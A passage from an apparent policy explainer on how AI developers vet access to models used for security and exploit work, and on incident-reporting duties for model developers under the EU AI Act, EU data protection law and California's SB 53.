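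Credits pay for using a model, but recipients still have to pass the vetting. Independent experts can't apply for the Anthropic tier that covers writing exploits, however good their record. OpenAI does consider individuals for Daybreak Red. Anthropic's stricter rule may be safer, since an employer can supervise its staff, but it excludes some of the people who find serious flaws.

One objection to restricting access is that it lets AI companies help decide which security firms succeed. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to the early version of Mythos. Security firms can apply to sell services in which their own staff operate the model, but Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly. Anthropic's own product, Claude Security, already runs on Mythos 5.2.

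Published criteria are better than private lobbying, but both companies can withdraw access at their discretion. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might be ideal for running large security projects like Glasswing in the medium term. Such a body could also hear appeals from firms that a developer turned away, and it wouldn't be selling a competing product.

### Duties in EU and California law

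The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any such model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. These developers must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The duties began in August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission enforce them from August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for a first report, such as two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days after a serious security breach, including theft of the model's weights.

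Under EU data protection law, a company that loses stored conversations usually has to tell the regulator within 72 hours. The law also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Losing access to a chatbot probably isn't significant enough for most people, but it might be for someone whose income depends on the account, which is another reason to have a person review bans.

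California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or warn an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights.

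Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires a developer to verify every customer's identity or report every ban. SB 53 counts theft of model weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A stolen API key wouldn't normally qualify, even if the thief used it for weeks to attack other companies.
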